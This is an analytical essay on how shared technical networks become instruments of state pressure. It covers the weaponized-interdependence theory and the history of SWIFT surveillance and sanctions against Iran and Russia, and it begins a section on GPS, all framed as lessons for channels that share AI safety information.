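# How Technical Data-Sharing Arrangements Become Instruments of Pressure, and What That Means for Shared AI Safety Information

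## How a shared network becomes a means of pressure

Banks, weather services, seismologists, airlines and software companies share technical data across borders. Most of the systems they use began as narrow arrangements among people who trusted one another, for practical jobs such as moving a payment or locating an earthquake. Governments later found other uses for some of them. A state that can compel the operator of such a system may read what passes through it or shut a rival out. Scholars of international relations call it weaponized interdependence when a state coerces others, or gathers intelligence about them, through a network they depend on.

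The problem now extends to AI. Companies, governments and researchers exchange AI safety and risk information, which includes incident reports, test results, findings of dangerous capabilities, safety methods and warnings about AI systems. Much of it passes through the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, often called AI safety institutes. Some of it is dual-use information, which can help people cause a harm as well as prevent it. Anyone designing channels for this information has reason to ask how some earlier channels became instruments of pressure and why others did not.

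The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" and set out the standard version of the idea in a 2019 article in the journal *International Security*. They explain how networks grow, what powers a central position in them gives, and what kind of state can use those powers.

### Why networks grow hubs

A network consists of nodes (such as banks, computers or laboratories) and the ties between them. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. In most large economic networks, a few nodes have a very high degree and the rest have a low one. The high-degree nodes are called hubs, and a large share of the network's traffic or connections passes through them.

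Networks can concentrate around a few hubs without anyone planning it, and Farrell and Newman list several commercial and practical causes. Newcomers tend to link to nodes that already have many links. A messaging service becomes more useful to each user as more people join. Operators save money by routing everything through one centre, and those who run central nodes gain knowledge that makes others want to link to them. Once a hub exists, a challenger must offer a better product and also persuade many users to switch at the same time. Even on the internet, which was designed to have no centre, roughly 300 cables now carry 97 percent of intercontinental traffic. Most hubs are in rich industrial countries, above all the United States, which led in the relevant technologies during the last wave of globalization.

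This contradicts an older, more reassuring view. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the leading liberal theorists of interdependence, granted that the United States looks like a hub at first approximation, but they expected several hubs to exist and thought lopsided ties would even out as others filled the gaps. Anne-Marie Slaughter pictured global society as a web with so many paths between any two points that influence comes from "power with" others instead of "power over" them. These writers knew that a state which buys a vital good from a single supplier is exposed to that supplier. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, points out that a country can leave such a two-party relationship more easily than a whole network. He also says that imbalances caused little concern because the United States seemed to be the one gaining from them.

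Much of the disagreement depends on how newcomers choose between hubs. Suppose one hub has 60 links, another has 40, and new members join one or the other, one at a time. If each newcomer chooses with probability proportional to the number of links, the larger hub gets 60 percent of them. If the probability is proportional to the square of the number of links, the larger hub gets 3,600 / (3,600 + 1,600), or about 69 percent.

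The nine-point difference in the larger hub's share of newcomers leads to different long-run outcomes. Under the proportional rule, the larger hub attracts newcomers at the share it already holds, so its expected share after one arrival is 60.6 / 101, or still 60 percent. Chance moves the actual share for a while before it settles, usually between 50 and 70 percent, and both hubs survive. Under the square rule, the larger hub holds 60 percent of the links but attracts 69 percent of newcomers, so its share rises, which increases its share of later arrivals. If chance is averaged out and each hub is measured by its number of links, (1 / smaller hub) − (1 / larger hub) stays fixed at 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120. The smaller hub therefore has 60 links when the larger has 120, and 100 when the larger has 600, and it never exceeds 120 however large the network becomes.

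Mathematicians have worked out the general case using balls that fall into bins, where a bin's chance of getting the next ball is proportional to the number it already holds, raised to some power. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* reports that any power above 1 gives one bin all but a negligible fraction of the balls, a power of exactly 1 gives a random split, and a power below 1 evens the bins out over time. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, found that with a power above 1, a bin holding more than half of a large number of balls will most likely keep its lead. Networks with many nodes follow a similar pattern. Krapivsky and Redner, in *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, found that proportional attachment produces a steeply unequal network with many hubs of different sizes, while anything stronger produces a single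 node linked to nearly all the others.

So Keohane and Nye's expectation fits a world in which size attracts newcomers only weakly. Farrell and Newman describe winner-take-all markets, which need the stronger rule, but they do not commit to a rule and consider the exact shape of the inequality unimportant. The shape does matter to a member worried about pressure, though. If newcomers join hubs only in proportion to the hubs' size, a second hub of decent size survives, and the member keeps an exit option, meaning a substitute it could use with tolerable losses if it left or were shut out.

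A wary government may let its banks or laboratories depend on somebody else's hub partly because nobody sees the danger. Drezner observes that embedded networks tend to exist for some time before anyone works out how to weaponize them, and that the long period without coercion reassures the members. Private firms and nonprofit bodies also build many of these networks, and a system run by a bankers' cooperative arouses less suspicion than a pipeline run by a foreign government. Drezner suggests this as one reason why coercion through energy and transport networks has worked less often.

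### What control of a hub gives a state

Whoever controls a hub gains two powers. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers could watch everyone else, is the ability to learn what others do from the information passing through the hub. The chokepoint effect is the ability to deny or limit others' use of the network. Neither power is new. Before the First World War, Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, and its military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them. Britain also held a near monopoly over the communications that international trade relied on, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

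Farrell and Newman say a state must meet two conditions to use these powers. First, it needs jurisdiction over the hub, meaning the legal or physical power to compel the operator. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. Second, it needs domestic laws and agencies that are able to give the order, and officials who are willing to. Drezner notes that US Treasury officials at first resisted financial sanctions because they thought them counterproductive, and were later surprised by how potent they were.

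The theory's leading example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative for bank messaging, where the United States and Europe together used both the power to collect information and the power to cut others off. American jurisdiction over the internet's hubs was at least as strong, but there Washington used only the first power. Its National Security Agency collected data from US technology companies under a programme code-named PRISM, and copied traffic in bulk from cable landing stations and exchange points. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency. The government did not use the second power because it had promised to let online business largely regulate itself, had few legal tools for ordering companies to cut foreigners off, and believed that an open internet served American interests. European governments lacked America's central location, and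 in finance they had no counterpart to the US Treasury's sanctions office.

This is the best evidence in the 2019 article for the second condition, because the country stays the same while the outcome varies with its institutions. It also suggests that a government can alter this condition, since the restraint rested on policy and law. The United States changed both for surveillance within a few years of the attacks of September 11, 2001.

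### How much a threat can extract

A hub gives its controller only so much leverage, and a deliberately simple formula shows where the ceiling lies. Let *L* be the loss that exclusion would cause a target with nothing to put in the hub's place. Let *S* be the full cost of a substitute, including whatever the substitute does worse. The target will then concede no more than the smaller of the two:

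concession ≤ min(*L*, *S*)

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) builds a full model of the world economy around a constraint of this kind. In the model, complying can never leave the target worse off than losing access would.

Suppose that a year's exclusion from a payment network would cost a country $100 million, and that a substitute would cost $200 million to build and $20 million a year to run. For a single year the substitute would cost $220 million, so the country would concede up to $100 million to stay in the network. If it expects to face the same demand for two years, it still does better to give in, at up to $200 million against $240 million. If it expects three, it should build, because concessions could cost $300 million and the substitute only $260 million. Once the substitute is built, running it costs only $20 million a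 year, so the country would concede at most $20 million to avoid another year's exclusion.

Threatening many countries at once reduces leverage even faster. If five countries split the cost of building a replacement system, each pays $40 million for construction and $20 million to run it, so none ever needs to make concessions worth more than $60 million.

Even a small alternative source of supply can considerably weaken a state's ability to apply pressure. Clayton and colleagues find that a state's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the entire supply of an input, so the difference between controlling 95 percent and 85 percent is large. Those ten points give a medium-sized economy a viable alternative. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an article by the same three economists in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, applies this to Russia. After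 Russia seized Crimea in 2014, it developed its own payment system and connected to systems based in China. The article treats this as part of the reason the sweeping financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

The formula assumes that the target believes the threat and weighs only material losses, but a government may refuse even a minor concession because it finds giving in humiliating. The formula also omits the losses that exclusion causes for the state that orders it. It does not apply to surveillance, where the target concedes nothing and may not know that anything has happened.

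### Five forms of pressure

Only those who control a hub can use the panopticon and chokepoint effects. Technical data-sharing arrangements also allow other kinds of pressure, some of which ordinary members can apply.

| Form | Who can apply it | What they do | What blunts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | The hub's controller | Reads the traffic, or learns from its pattern | Encryption; keeping sensitive data away from the hub |
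| Excluding | The hub's controller | Denies a member use of the network | An exit option |
| Degrading | The hub's controller | Keeps a member connected but makes the service slower, coarser or less reliable | An exit option; a way to measure quality |
| Withholding | Any contributor whose data others need | Stops supplying its own data | Other sources of the same data |
| Falsifying | A contributor or the hub's controller | Supplies or passes on data it knows to be wrong | Independent measurements |

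Withholding does not require a hub, so the two conditions of the 2019 theory do not apply to it. Its force depends on whether the contributor has something that nobody else can supply. The clearest precedent involves goods rather than data. In a 2010 dispute, China held back exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, to put pressure on Japan. Drezner counts this among the rare cases in which China seems to have used its leverage successfully, but adds that it weakened that leverage in the long term.

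Degrading or falsifying data, unlike exclusion, may go unnoticed by the victim. A bank knows when it can no longer send messages, but a ship's navigator with a slightly wrong position, or a forecaster with a doctored temperature reading, may blame bad equipment. This makes both methods easy to deny. Discovery also harms everyone on the network, since a member who finds one false reading has reason to doubt the rest.

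Two further terms describe changes in the arrangement itself. Purpose expansion is the use of shared data or access for purposes other than those the parties made the arrangement for. It need not be hostile, and members sometimes agree to it, but people who sent e-mails through American companies had no say when intelligence agencies began to read them. Capture occurs when one party or bloc gains control of a shared system and then runs it for its own ends. Unlike purpose expansion, it always involves a change in who is in charge.

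Fear that one government will take control of a shared network can do damage even if that never happens. ICANN, the California nonprofit that manages the internet's domain names, worked for years under a contract with the US Department of Commerce that gave the US government an implicit veto. Farrell and Newman interpret the veto as a safeguard against other governments taking over the system, rather than a tool for meddling. Other governments still contested the arrangement in 2005 and 2012. The pressure grew after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, released National Security Agency documents in 2013, and the United States gave up its role in 2016.

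### Retaliation, exit and the critics

Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019 that states stay locked into a network only while staying does them more good than harm. They argued that the more a state that controls a hub uses that control to put pressure on others, the more those others will isolate themselves, retaliate or build ways around it. They gave the example of China, whose government undertook a major review of its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE off from its suppliers. They thought the greatest danger to American power was that European allies, who control key nodes themselves or could credibly build alternatives, would defect.

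Later events have made Farrell and Newman firmer on this point. Farrell's page for *The Weaponized World Economy*, their 2025 cover story for *Foreign Affairs*, describes the United States as finding out how it feels to be the target. In *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, a September 2026 interview with the economist Paul Krugman, Farrell said that the situation "was not an equilibrium" unless the state doing the weaponizing was extremely careful. Each use prompts others to defend themselves or retaliate. Clayton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, each country that leaves a network makes it less valuable to those that remain, which leads more to leave, and all countries end up poorer than they would have been without the coercion. A dominant state can therefore gain by committing to rules that limit its own threats, because the commitment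 keeps other countries in the network that gives it power.

Some critics question how broadly the idea applies. Drezner complains that public commentary suggests "anything and everything has been weaponized", and *Is No Network Safe From Weaponized Interdependence?*, Lawfare's review of his volume, also asks when and how the concepts apply. Their concern is reasonable, since Krugman (2026), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, groups Iran's closing of the Strait of Hormuz and American tariff threats against Canada with control of the dollar system. The 2019 article uses a stricter definition, which separates network power from the power of a large market, used in tariff threats, and from one country's dependence on another. It also excludes markets with many suppliers and no central point of control, citing oil as an example.

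A more damaging objection is that the pressure often fails. Drezner argues that control of a network makes coercion easier to attempt but does little to help it succeed. A state threatens more often because it no longer needs a coalition and can threaten allies as readily as enemies. When he wrote, American financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela under the first Trump administration had not produced concessions, although threats against European firms that traded with such countries had worked. Much of this is consistent with Farrell and Newman's theory, which sets out to explain who can impose costs and collect information, not who gets their way. Drezner also allows that surveillance may be an exception, because better information lets a state target its pressure more precisely.

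*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) raises a different problem. An account based on hubs explains why some states have leverage, but it treats the target's response as a result of its place in the network. The response also depends on who inside the country is harmed and what influence they have. The 2019 article looks closely at domestic institutions, but mainly those of the state applying the pressure. About the target, it says little more than that resistance depends partly on how independent the government is of businesses that want to keep the benefits of a central network. The min(*L*, *S*) formula has the same gap.

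Farrell and Newman reasonably call their two case histories a plausibility probe. Both concern networks that private organizations built, in which the United States held a commanding position and chose to use it. Two such cases can show that the mechanism exists, but not how often a shared system escapes it, or whether it works in the same way where scientists and public agencies supply the data and no single country owns the centre.

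## SWIFT bank messages as a tool of surveillance and sanctions

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money. If a company in France owes a supplier in Japan, the company's bank sends a SWIFT message to a Japanese bank where it keeps an account, asking that bank to take the sum from the account and pass it to the supplier's bank. The banks then move the money by changing the entries in their own books or using Japan's domestic settlement system. Bankers call this correspondent banking because one bank acts as the other's agent. SWIFT confirms who sent the message, checks that it follows the standard format, delivers it and keeps a copy for a limited time.

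A bank cut off from SWIFT therefore still has its money, and may still have partners willing to deal with it, but it loses the fast, standard and trusted way to send them instructions. It could use e-mail or telephone, but the other bank would have to verify and retype each instruction. Anyone who can read SWIFT's copies of the messages learns who paid whom, how much and through which banks, without access to the accounts.

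### A cooperative that banks built to avoid depending on one bank

Before SWIFT, banks sent instructions by telex, a network of linked teleprinters. A single cross-border payment could take more than ten telex messages, according to Scott and Zachariadis's 2014 history, *The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT)*. Clerks used printed tables to work out a security code for each message by hand, and every bank worded its instructions differently. Several large banks began to design private networks, and 68 American and European banks jointly funded a study of a shared one.

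The consultants recommended a cooperative with members worldwide. New York and London were such rivals that the planners wanted a headquarters in neither. They considered Amsterdam and then chose Brussels for its stability and its legal and tax rules. In May 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication under Belgian law. (The company now writes its name as Swift.)

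The founders still had to persuade enough banks to use SWIFT. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, had joined the study while developing its own message standard, MARTI. The bank told its correspondents that after 31 March 1975 it would send back any instruction in another format. Renato Polo, a banker at the time, recalled that the choice was to make "yourself captive to one correspondent" or refuse. The banks refused, and many more of them joined SWIFT, which had 270 members by the end of 1975. SWIFT carried its first message in May 1977, and First National City closed MARTI the same year.

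The American bank's ultimatum failed because the banks it targeted were already building SWIFT as a substitute and sharing the cost. They owned the cooperative jointly, a formula allotted the seats on its board, and sender and receiver both had to adapt to a common format. These rules protected the banks from one another, but joint ownership did not protect them from a government with legal power over the company. According to Scott and Zachariadis, the founders were thinking about efficient payments between members and did not foresee how far the network would spread.

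### Growth and the 1997 settlement

The figures up to 2012 in this table come from Scott and Zachariadis, and those for 2024 from Swift's *Annual review 2024*.

| Year | Institutions connected | Countries and territories | Messages in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 518 | 22 | 3.4 million |
| 1987 | 2,360 | 64 | 222 million |
| 1997 | 6,176 | 164 | 812 million |
| 2007 | 8,332 | 208 | 3.5 billion |
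| 2012 | 10,279 | 212 | 4.6 billion |
| 2024 | More than 11,500 | 224 | 13.4 billion |

Farrell and Newman give a different figure for 1977, about 3,000 messages. That would mean about six messages per institution in nearly eight months of operation. Their source, Scott and Zachariadis, counts traffic in thousands, so Farrell and Newman seem to have read an entry of 3,400, meaning 3.4 million, without its unit. Swift's own history supports the larger number. It reports 10 million messages within the first 12 months, which is consistent with 3.4 million by December 1977 and 21.6 million in all of 1978. The error doesn't affect Farrell and Newman's argument, but it understates SWIFT's early traffic about a thousandfold.

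In the 1970s Europe's state telephone authorities, afraid of losing telex income, tried to charge SWIFT by the volume of its traffic, and SWIFT complained to the European Commission that they were abusing a dominant position. Twenty years later SWIFT faced the same complaint. La Poste, the French post office, applied to join in 1994, and SWIFT rejected it because it was not a full bank. The Commission opened proceedings in March 1997. It argued that no other network could connect banks anywhere in the world, so refusing an institution amounted to shutting it out of international transfers. SWIFT disagreed but promised to admit any institution that met the European criteria for joining a domestic payment system, and the Commission suspended its case.

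Farrell and Newman call this a ruling, although it ended in a negotiated promise, and say that it led more institutions to join SWIFT and depend on it. Growth in membership slowed after 1997, however, and dependence deepened mainly because institutions already on the network sent more messages over it. The number of connected institutions rose 72 percent in the five years before 1997 and only 23 percent in the five years after. Traffic doubled in the earlier period and grew by a factor of 2.2 in the later one.

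The settlement's open-access requirement was a sensible remedy for a monopoly, but it also made a second hub less likely, because an institution that SWIFT has to admit has little reason to pay for another network. That may have been the settlement's more important effect. Open access protected institutions from exclusion by SWIFT but not by a government.

### How the US Treasury came to read the messages

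Governments took an interest in the messages well before 2001. In 1992 SWIFT's new chief executive, Leonard Schrank, met an official of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The task force wanted to trace drug money. Schrank later said this was when SWIFT began "to think the unthinkable", that the authorities might want its data. SWIFT refused to disclose any messages. It said that it only carried them, as a telephone company carries calls, and that investigators should go to the banks.

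SWIFT's one concession was to add a compulsory field to its payment message for the details of whoever had ordered the payment. The system rejects a message without it. SWIFT had kept the messages private, but the new field made them more useful to any government that could force SWIFT to hand them over.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury asked for the data, SWIFT refused again, and the Treasury issued subpoenas, which are legally binding. This began the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. The Treasury could enforce the subpoenas because SWIFT kept two identical sets of its records, one in Europe and one at a centre in Virginia. Keeping a second copy is a standard engineering precaution, but this one put messages between two European banks within reach of American law. SWIFT complied after negotiating limits on what the Treasury could search for and an audit of its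 searches. Customers learned of the programme only when *The New York Times* and other newspapers revealed it on 23 June 2006.

In September 2006 Belgium's data privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had not fully complied with Belgian and European law, and an EU advisory group agreed in November. SWIFT replied that it had no choice but to obey a subpoena. In December 2008, after long discussions with the company, the Belgian commission reversed many of its findings.

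SWIFT's most consequential response was its 2007 decision to divide its network into two zones and store messages within Europe only at European centres. When the change took effect on 1 January 2010, the Treasury lost its legal power to demand those messages and needed Europe's consent to keep receiving them.

EU governments had tried to settle the matter by signing an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament a say in it. Parliament refused its consent in February 2010, although the Obama administration had lobbied hard to keep the programme through Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner. The EU then ended the agreement with a notice that Statewatch's *EU-USA* reproduces. Parliament approved a revised version in July, and it came into force on 1 August 2010.

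Until 2010, the Treasury agreed the limits on its surveillance privately with SWIFT, which could not refuse. Once the data was stored in Europe, the Treasury had to accept outside checks written into a treaty. European governments did not use their new position to stop the surveillance, because they wanted its results. Farrell and Newman report that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the surveillance so long as the United States shared those results.

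### The safeguards in the 2010 agreement

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) is the most detailed recent account of how the safeguards work. It covers the three years to November 2021 and was the sixth such review.

In most months the US Treasury asks SWIFT for certain types of message from certain regions and sends a copy of the request to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request is based on current terrorist threats and is as narrow as possible. Once Europol approves it, SWIFT must supply the data. The Treasury receives whole categories of messages in bulk and searches them afterwards. It will not publish how many it receives, saying that terrorists could use the figure to work out which messages to avoid. The transfers exclude payments within the single euro payments area.

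Europol handled 33 requests in the three years, took an average of two days on each, and never needed to ask for more information. Based on its own evaluations, the Treasury recommended dropping two types of message and replacing three jurisdictions with three others.

Europol is an awkward choice to check requests for data transfers because it benefits from the searches. Almost half of the leads they produced went to Europol, which also submitted 52 search requests and passed on 456 from EU member states. An agency that wants the results is poorly placed to object that a transfer is too large. The Commission found that Europol was fully accomplishing its task, but stressed that cooperation on threats must stay separate from checking transfer requests.

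A Treasury analyst has to record a link to terrorism before the system will run a search. Three full-time overseers appointed by SWIFT and another appointed by the Commission can watch searches as they happen, demand an explanation and block them. They checked all 29,807 searches in the period, queried 697 (2.3 percent) and blocked 114 (0.4 percent) because the search terms were too broad. This looks like the strongest safeguard, since people from outside the Treasury see every search and have blocked some.

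The review team's own test was much weaker. The team examined 20 searches, some with classified details removed, and found no breach. If 5 percent of searches had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have had a 36 percent chance of containing no breach. Confidence that the Treasury keeps to the rules therefore depends mainly on the overseers.

**Retention limits.** The Treasury has to delete messages within five years of receiving them unless an analyst has extracted them, and its system has done this automatically since 2018. In September 2020 it discovered that it still held some data past the limit, because a copy had remained after a move between storage systems. Analysts had not been able to search the copy, and auditors watched its deletion a week later.

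Messages that an analyst has opened are a bigger problem, because the Treasury may keep them for as long as an investigation needs them. Every opened message counts as extracted, even though analysts look at most of them for only a few seconds. The reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes these messages, and the Treasury had not identified any extracted data that it needed to delete. It said it was working on a system change to return unused messages to the five-year pool.

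**Joint reviews and individual rights.** The EU's team consisted of two Commission officials and representatives of two national data protection authorities. They signed non-disclosure agreements, read some documents only on Treasury premises, and let the Treasury check their report for classified material before publication. The reviewers recorded an American assurance that no US agency had collected SWIFT's data in the EU outside the agreement since 2010, but they do not describe testing it. Individuals can ask through their national authority whether the Treasury has respected their rights. Nobody did so in the three years, and nobody has ever brought a claim for redress in the United States.

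European use of the programme has grown, from 15 search requests in its first six months to 508 in the latest three years. Of the latest requests, 202 produced no results, and the number of leads fell to 47,845 from 70,439 in the previous review period. The Commission calls the programme a key instrument against terrorism and lists cases in which it helped, including the investigation of an attack in Vienna. The Treasury supplied many of these examples, and they cannot show how many investigations would have succeeded without the data. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which monitors counterterrorism programmes, judged in 2020 that the programme had significant value and protected privacy appropriately.

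The agreement has kept the searches close to their stated purpose, as far as outsiders can tell, but it has done less to limit how much data the Treasury collects.

### Iran: a European order in 2012, an American threat in 2018

In January 2012, United Against Nuclear Iran, an American advocacy group founded by former US officials, wrote to SWIFT demanding that it expel its 19 Iranian member banks and 25 other Iranian users. The group found allies in Congress, and three days after the letter the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. SWIFT said it would carry out whatever the United States and the EU agreed. On 15 March the EU prohibited messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Gottfried Leibbrandt, who became SWIFT's chief executive that year, said there were 24 of these banks.

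The United States supplied much of the pressure, but the EU gave the order, which bound SWIFT under EU law because it is a Belgian company. The order covered only the listed banks, although some members of Congress had wanted to isolate the whole country. SWIFT had little traffic to lose, since Iranian institutions sent and received fewer than 2.3 million messages in 2010, or about one in every 1,800 on the network.

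Iran's behaviour in the later nuclear negotiations is the best evidence that the exclusion hurt it. Its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made ending the SWIFT ban a top priority, and the 2015 agreement provided for this. However, Iran was also under many other sanctions, so nobody can say how much the ban contributed to its willingness to bargain. Scott and Zachariadis, who wrote before the deal, noted that Iranian banks were already finding other ways to move funds.

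In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement and threatened to reimpose the restrictions, while the EU wanted Iran to stay connected. No European order now required SWIFT to act, but it disconnected key Iranian banks and said it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. The United States had compelled SWIFT with a threat, against the wishes of the EU, whose law SWIFT must follow.

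Farrell and Newman thought that the United States might have struggled to act alone against united European opposition, because SWIFT is based in Europe. The events of 2018 suggest that a hub's location matters less when its owners are vulnerable to American sanctions. Those sanctions can reach foreign firms that need the American financial system, and SWIFT is owned by banks, which need that system more than most firms do.

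In response, European politicians discussed creating payment channels that Washington could not close. France, Germany and Britain set up one, INSTEX, in 2019 to handle trade with Iran. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

### Russian banks: from messaging bans to transaction bans

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks, and a few months later it added Sberbank, Russia's largest. The United States and other allies supported these steps, but the legal order again came from the EU. The EU left Gazprombank connected at first because European companies used it to pay for Russian gas. The EU therefore chose which banks to cut off based on Europe's own likely losses, whereas with Iran it had given up very little trade over the network.

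In July 2025 the EU replaced its messaging bans with full transaction bans. The messaging bans required SWIFT to stop carrying a bank's messages, but European firms could still deal with the bank if they could communicate with it another way. The transaction bans prohibit all EU businesses from dealing with the bank by any route. This moved much of the burden of enforcement from SWIFT to every firm under EU jurisdiction, which suggests that disconnection alone had not stopped the payments.

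In a further round of sanctions on 23 July 2026, the EU extended its transaction ban to 33 more Russian credit and financial institutions, according to *21st package of sanctions*, an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) puts the total at more than 100 Russian banks. The package also froze the assets of 94 banks and major financial institutions.

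The package reached beyond Russia. It banned transactions with a Kyrgyz bank connected to Russia's own messaging system, three other non-Russian banks that had helped circumvent sanctions, and 14 cryptocurrency platforms in places such as Georgia, Panama and the United Arab Emirates.

### Chinese and Russian substitutes

Unlike SWIFT, China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) settles payments. It does so in renminbi, the Chinese currency, and also offers its own messaging service. FXC Intelligence (2026), a payments data company, counted 194 direct participants at the end of March 2026 and 1,597 indirect ones, which have to go through a direct participant. Mainland Chinese institutions make up 35 percent of the indirect participants, and those elsewhere in Asia another 38 percent.

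CIPS handled about 36,000 payments a day in March 2026, worth 920.5 billion renminbi ($133.5 billion), and set a one-day record of 1.22 trillion renminbi in April. By May the daily average had fallen to 674 billion. SWIFT carried 53.3 million messages a day in 2024. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because one payment may need several messages and much of SWIFT's traffic concerns securities, but SWIFT's is about 1,500 times as large.

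Many CIPS payments also still depend on SWIFT. Steil's *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions* cites an estimate that SWIFT messages accompanied 80 percent of them in 2022. China can settle these payments without any Western institution, but the banks still send each other instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian company. A government that cut the banks off from SWIFT would disrupt the payments even if it had no control over the settlement system.

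The share has probably fallen since then. Only direct participants can send CIPS's own messages with their payments, and the number of direct participants rose from 139 to 193 between 2024 and 2026. But Steil gives no later estimate, and FXC Intelligence reported in 2026 that CIPS still relied on SWIFT for a large proportion of transactions.

Steil also cites currency figures as evidence. The renminbi's share of payments by value on SWIFT fell from a peak of 4.74 percent in 2024 to 3.13 percent in January 2026, according to Swift's *RMB Tracker* (2026). The dollar's share was 49.68 percent. Steil argues that the renminbi has not become less important, and that its messages have moved to CIPS, where payments have risen as the renminbi's share on SWIFT has fallen. This is plausible, but the match in timing does not prove it. Swift also warns in the tracker that the figures can change for unrelated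 reasons, such as banks adopting different message types.

Russia's substitute for SWIFT is a messaging network called SPFS (the Russian initials for System for Transfer of Financial Messages). It can replace SWIFT inside Russia, where the government can tell banks to use it. Abroad it is useful only if foreign banks connect, and those that do now risk losing their business with Europe, as the Kyrgyz bank did. In the min(*L*, *S*) formula, the EU is raising *S*, the cost of a substitute, by punishing others who join it. This approach would be harder to use against China, because far more banks and companies would lose by giving up their Chinese business.

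### Whether exclusion has worked, and whether it has driven users away

The Commission, which proposes EU sanctions and so has an interest in calling them effective, says that they are working and have "effectively cut Russia off from the global financial system." It reports that Russia has used up more than two-thirds of the liquid assets in its sovereign wealth fund since the war began, and that Russia's economy shrank by 0.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026. But Russia had kept fighting for more than four years, and the same announcement forecasts growth of 1.3 percent for the year and adds penalties for banks, crypto platforms and payment networks that still move Russian money.

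These figures are evidence that sanctions as a whole are costly, but they do not separate the effect of losing SWIFT from the effects of lost energy sales, export bans and frozen assets. The Iranian case is stronger evidence that losing SWIFT matters, because Iran's negotiators specifically asked for reconnection and made concessions in a deal that included it. Disconnection did not produce results quickly or by itself in either case.

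Evidence of a broad move away from SWIFT is also weak. SWIFT's traffic almost tripled between 2012, when it first disconnected sanctioned banks, and 2024. Swift's *A year of shared progress* (2025) reports double-digit growth in 2025 and a record day of more than 68 million messages. Not every gain for CIPS is a reaction to Western pressure, either. FXC Intelligence links the March 2026 surge to the US attacks on Iran and rising demand for renminbi to settle oil trades, but it also cites an economist who credits the currency's stability and the growing number of CIPS participants.

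Total traffic is a poor measure of leverage, though. A Chinese bank that connects to CIPS as a precaution may still send nearly all its messages over SWIFT, but a threat to disconnect it has lost some of its force because the bank has already paid most of the cost of a substitute. The countries most likely to face sanctions have the strongest reason to prepare this way, so leverage can shrink where governments would most want to use it, even as the network as a whole grows. Leibbrandt saw the risk in 2012, when he warned that SWIFT could become the "tool of choice" for imposing sanctions on a whole series of countries.

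For now, this preparation mainly protects trade in renminbi. A bank that needs dollars or euros still needs partners that are subject to American or European law, and CIPS cannot supply them. Governments that exclude banks from SWIFT also risk weakening their own surveillance. When a bank moves its payment messages from SWIFT to CIPS, those messages are no longer in the data that the US Treasury requests from SWIFT, so American and European investigators can no longer see them.

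## GPS as a free signal under one government's control

The US military operates the Global Positioning System (GPS), a group of satellites that anyone with a receiver can use for free. Ships, phones and missiles use it to find their position, and banks and power grids use it to get the exact time. The US government has complete jurisdiction over GPS because it owns the satellites and can change what they transmit without asking a company or an ally. However, it cannot use the satellites to watch people, because users never send them anything.

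### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and continually broadcasts the time and its own location. A receiver notes when the signal arrives, works out how long it travelled, and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get the distance. The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so this distance is slightly wrong too. Suppose the receiver is at an unknown position (*x*, *y*, *z*) and its clock is fast by *b* seconds. For a satellite *i* at a known position (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*, *zᵢ*), the measured distance *ρᵢ* is

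*ρᵢ* = √[(*x* − *xᵢ*)² + (*y* − *yᵢ*)² + (*z* − *zᵢ*)²] + *c·b*

where *c* is the speed of light. The equation has four unknowns, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites, as Wilson notes in *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (2017), a staff paper for a commission of the US Congress. Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden (2023), in *China's BeiDou*, put the minimum at three, but three are enough only for a receiver that has a perfect clock or already knows its altitude. Small timing errors matter a great deal. Light covers about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a satellite clock that is wrong by that much puts the measured distance out by 300 metres.

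GPS broadcasts in one direction, so the United States cannot use the signal to count its users, let alone identify them. Phones that report their position to app companies do so over the internet. GPS therefore gives the United States a chokepoint but not a panopticon. Unlike SWIFT, which can disconnect a single bank, a GPS satellite cannot exclude a single ship. The United States can degrade the open signal for everyone, or jam it in a chosen area with a transmitter on the same frequency. It can also encrypt a better signal and give the keys only to its allies.

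### Selective Availability

GPS began as a Defense Department project, and its first satellite was launched in 1978. Sewall and colleagues date civilian access to 1983, when the US government opened the standard service to commercial airlines. SWIFT, by contrast, began in private business and was later put to state use.

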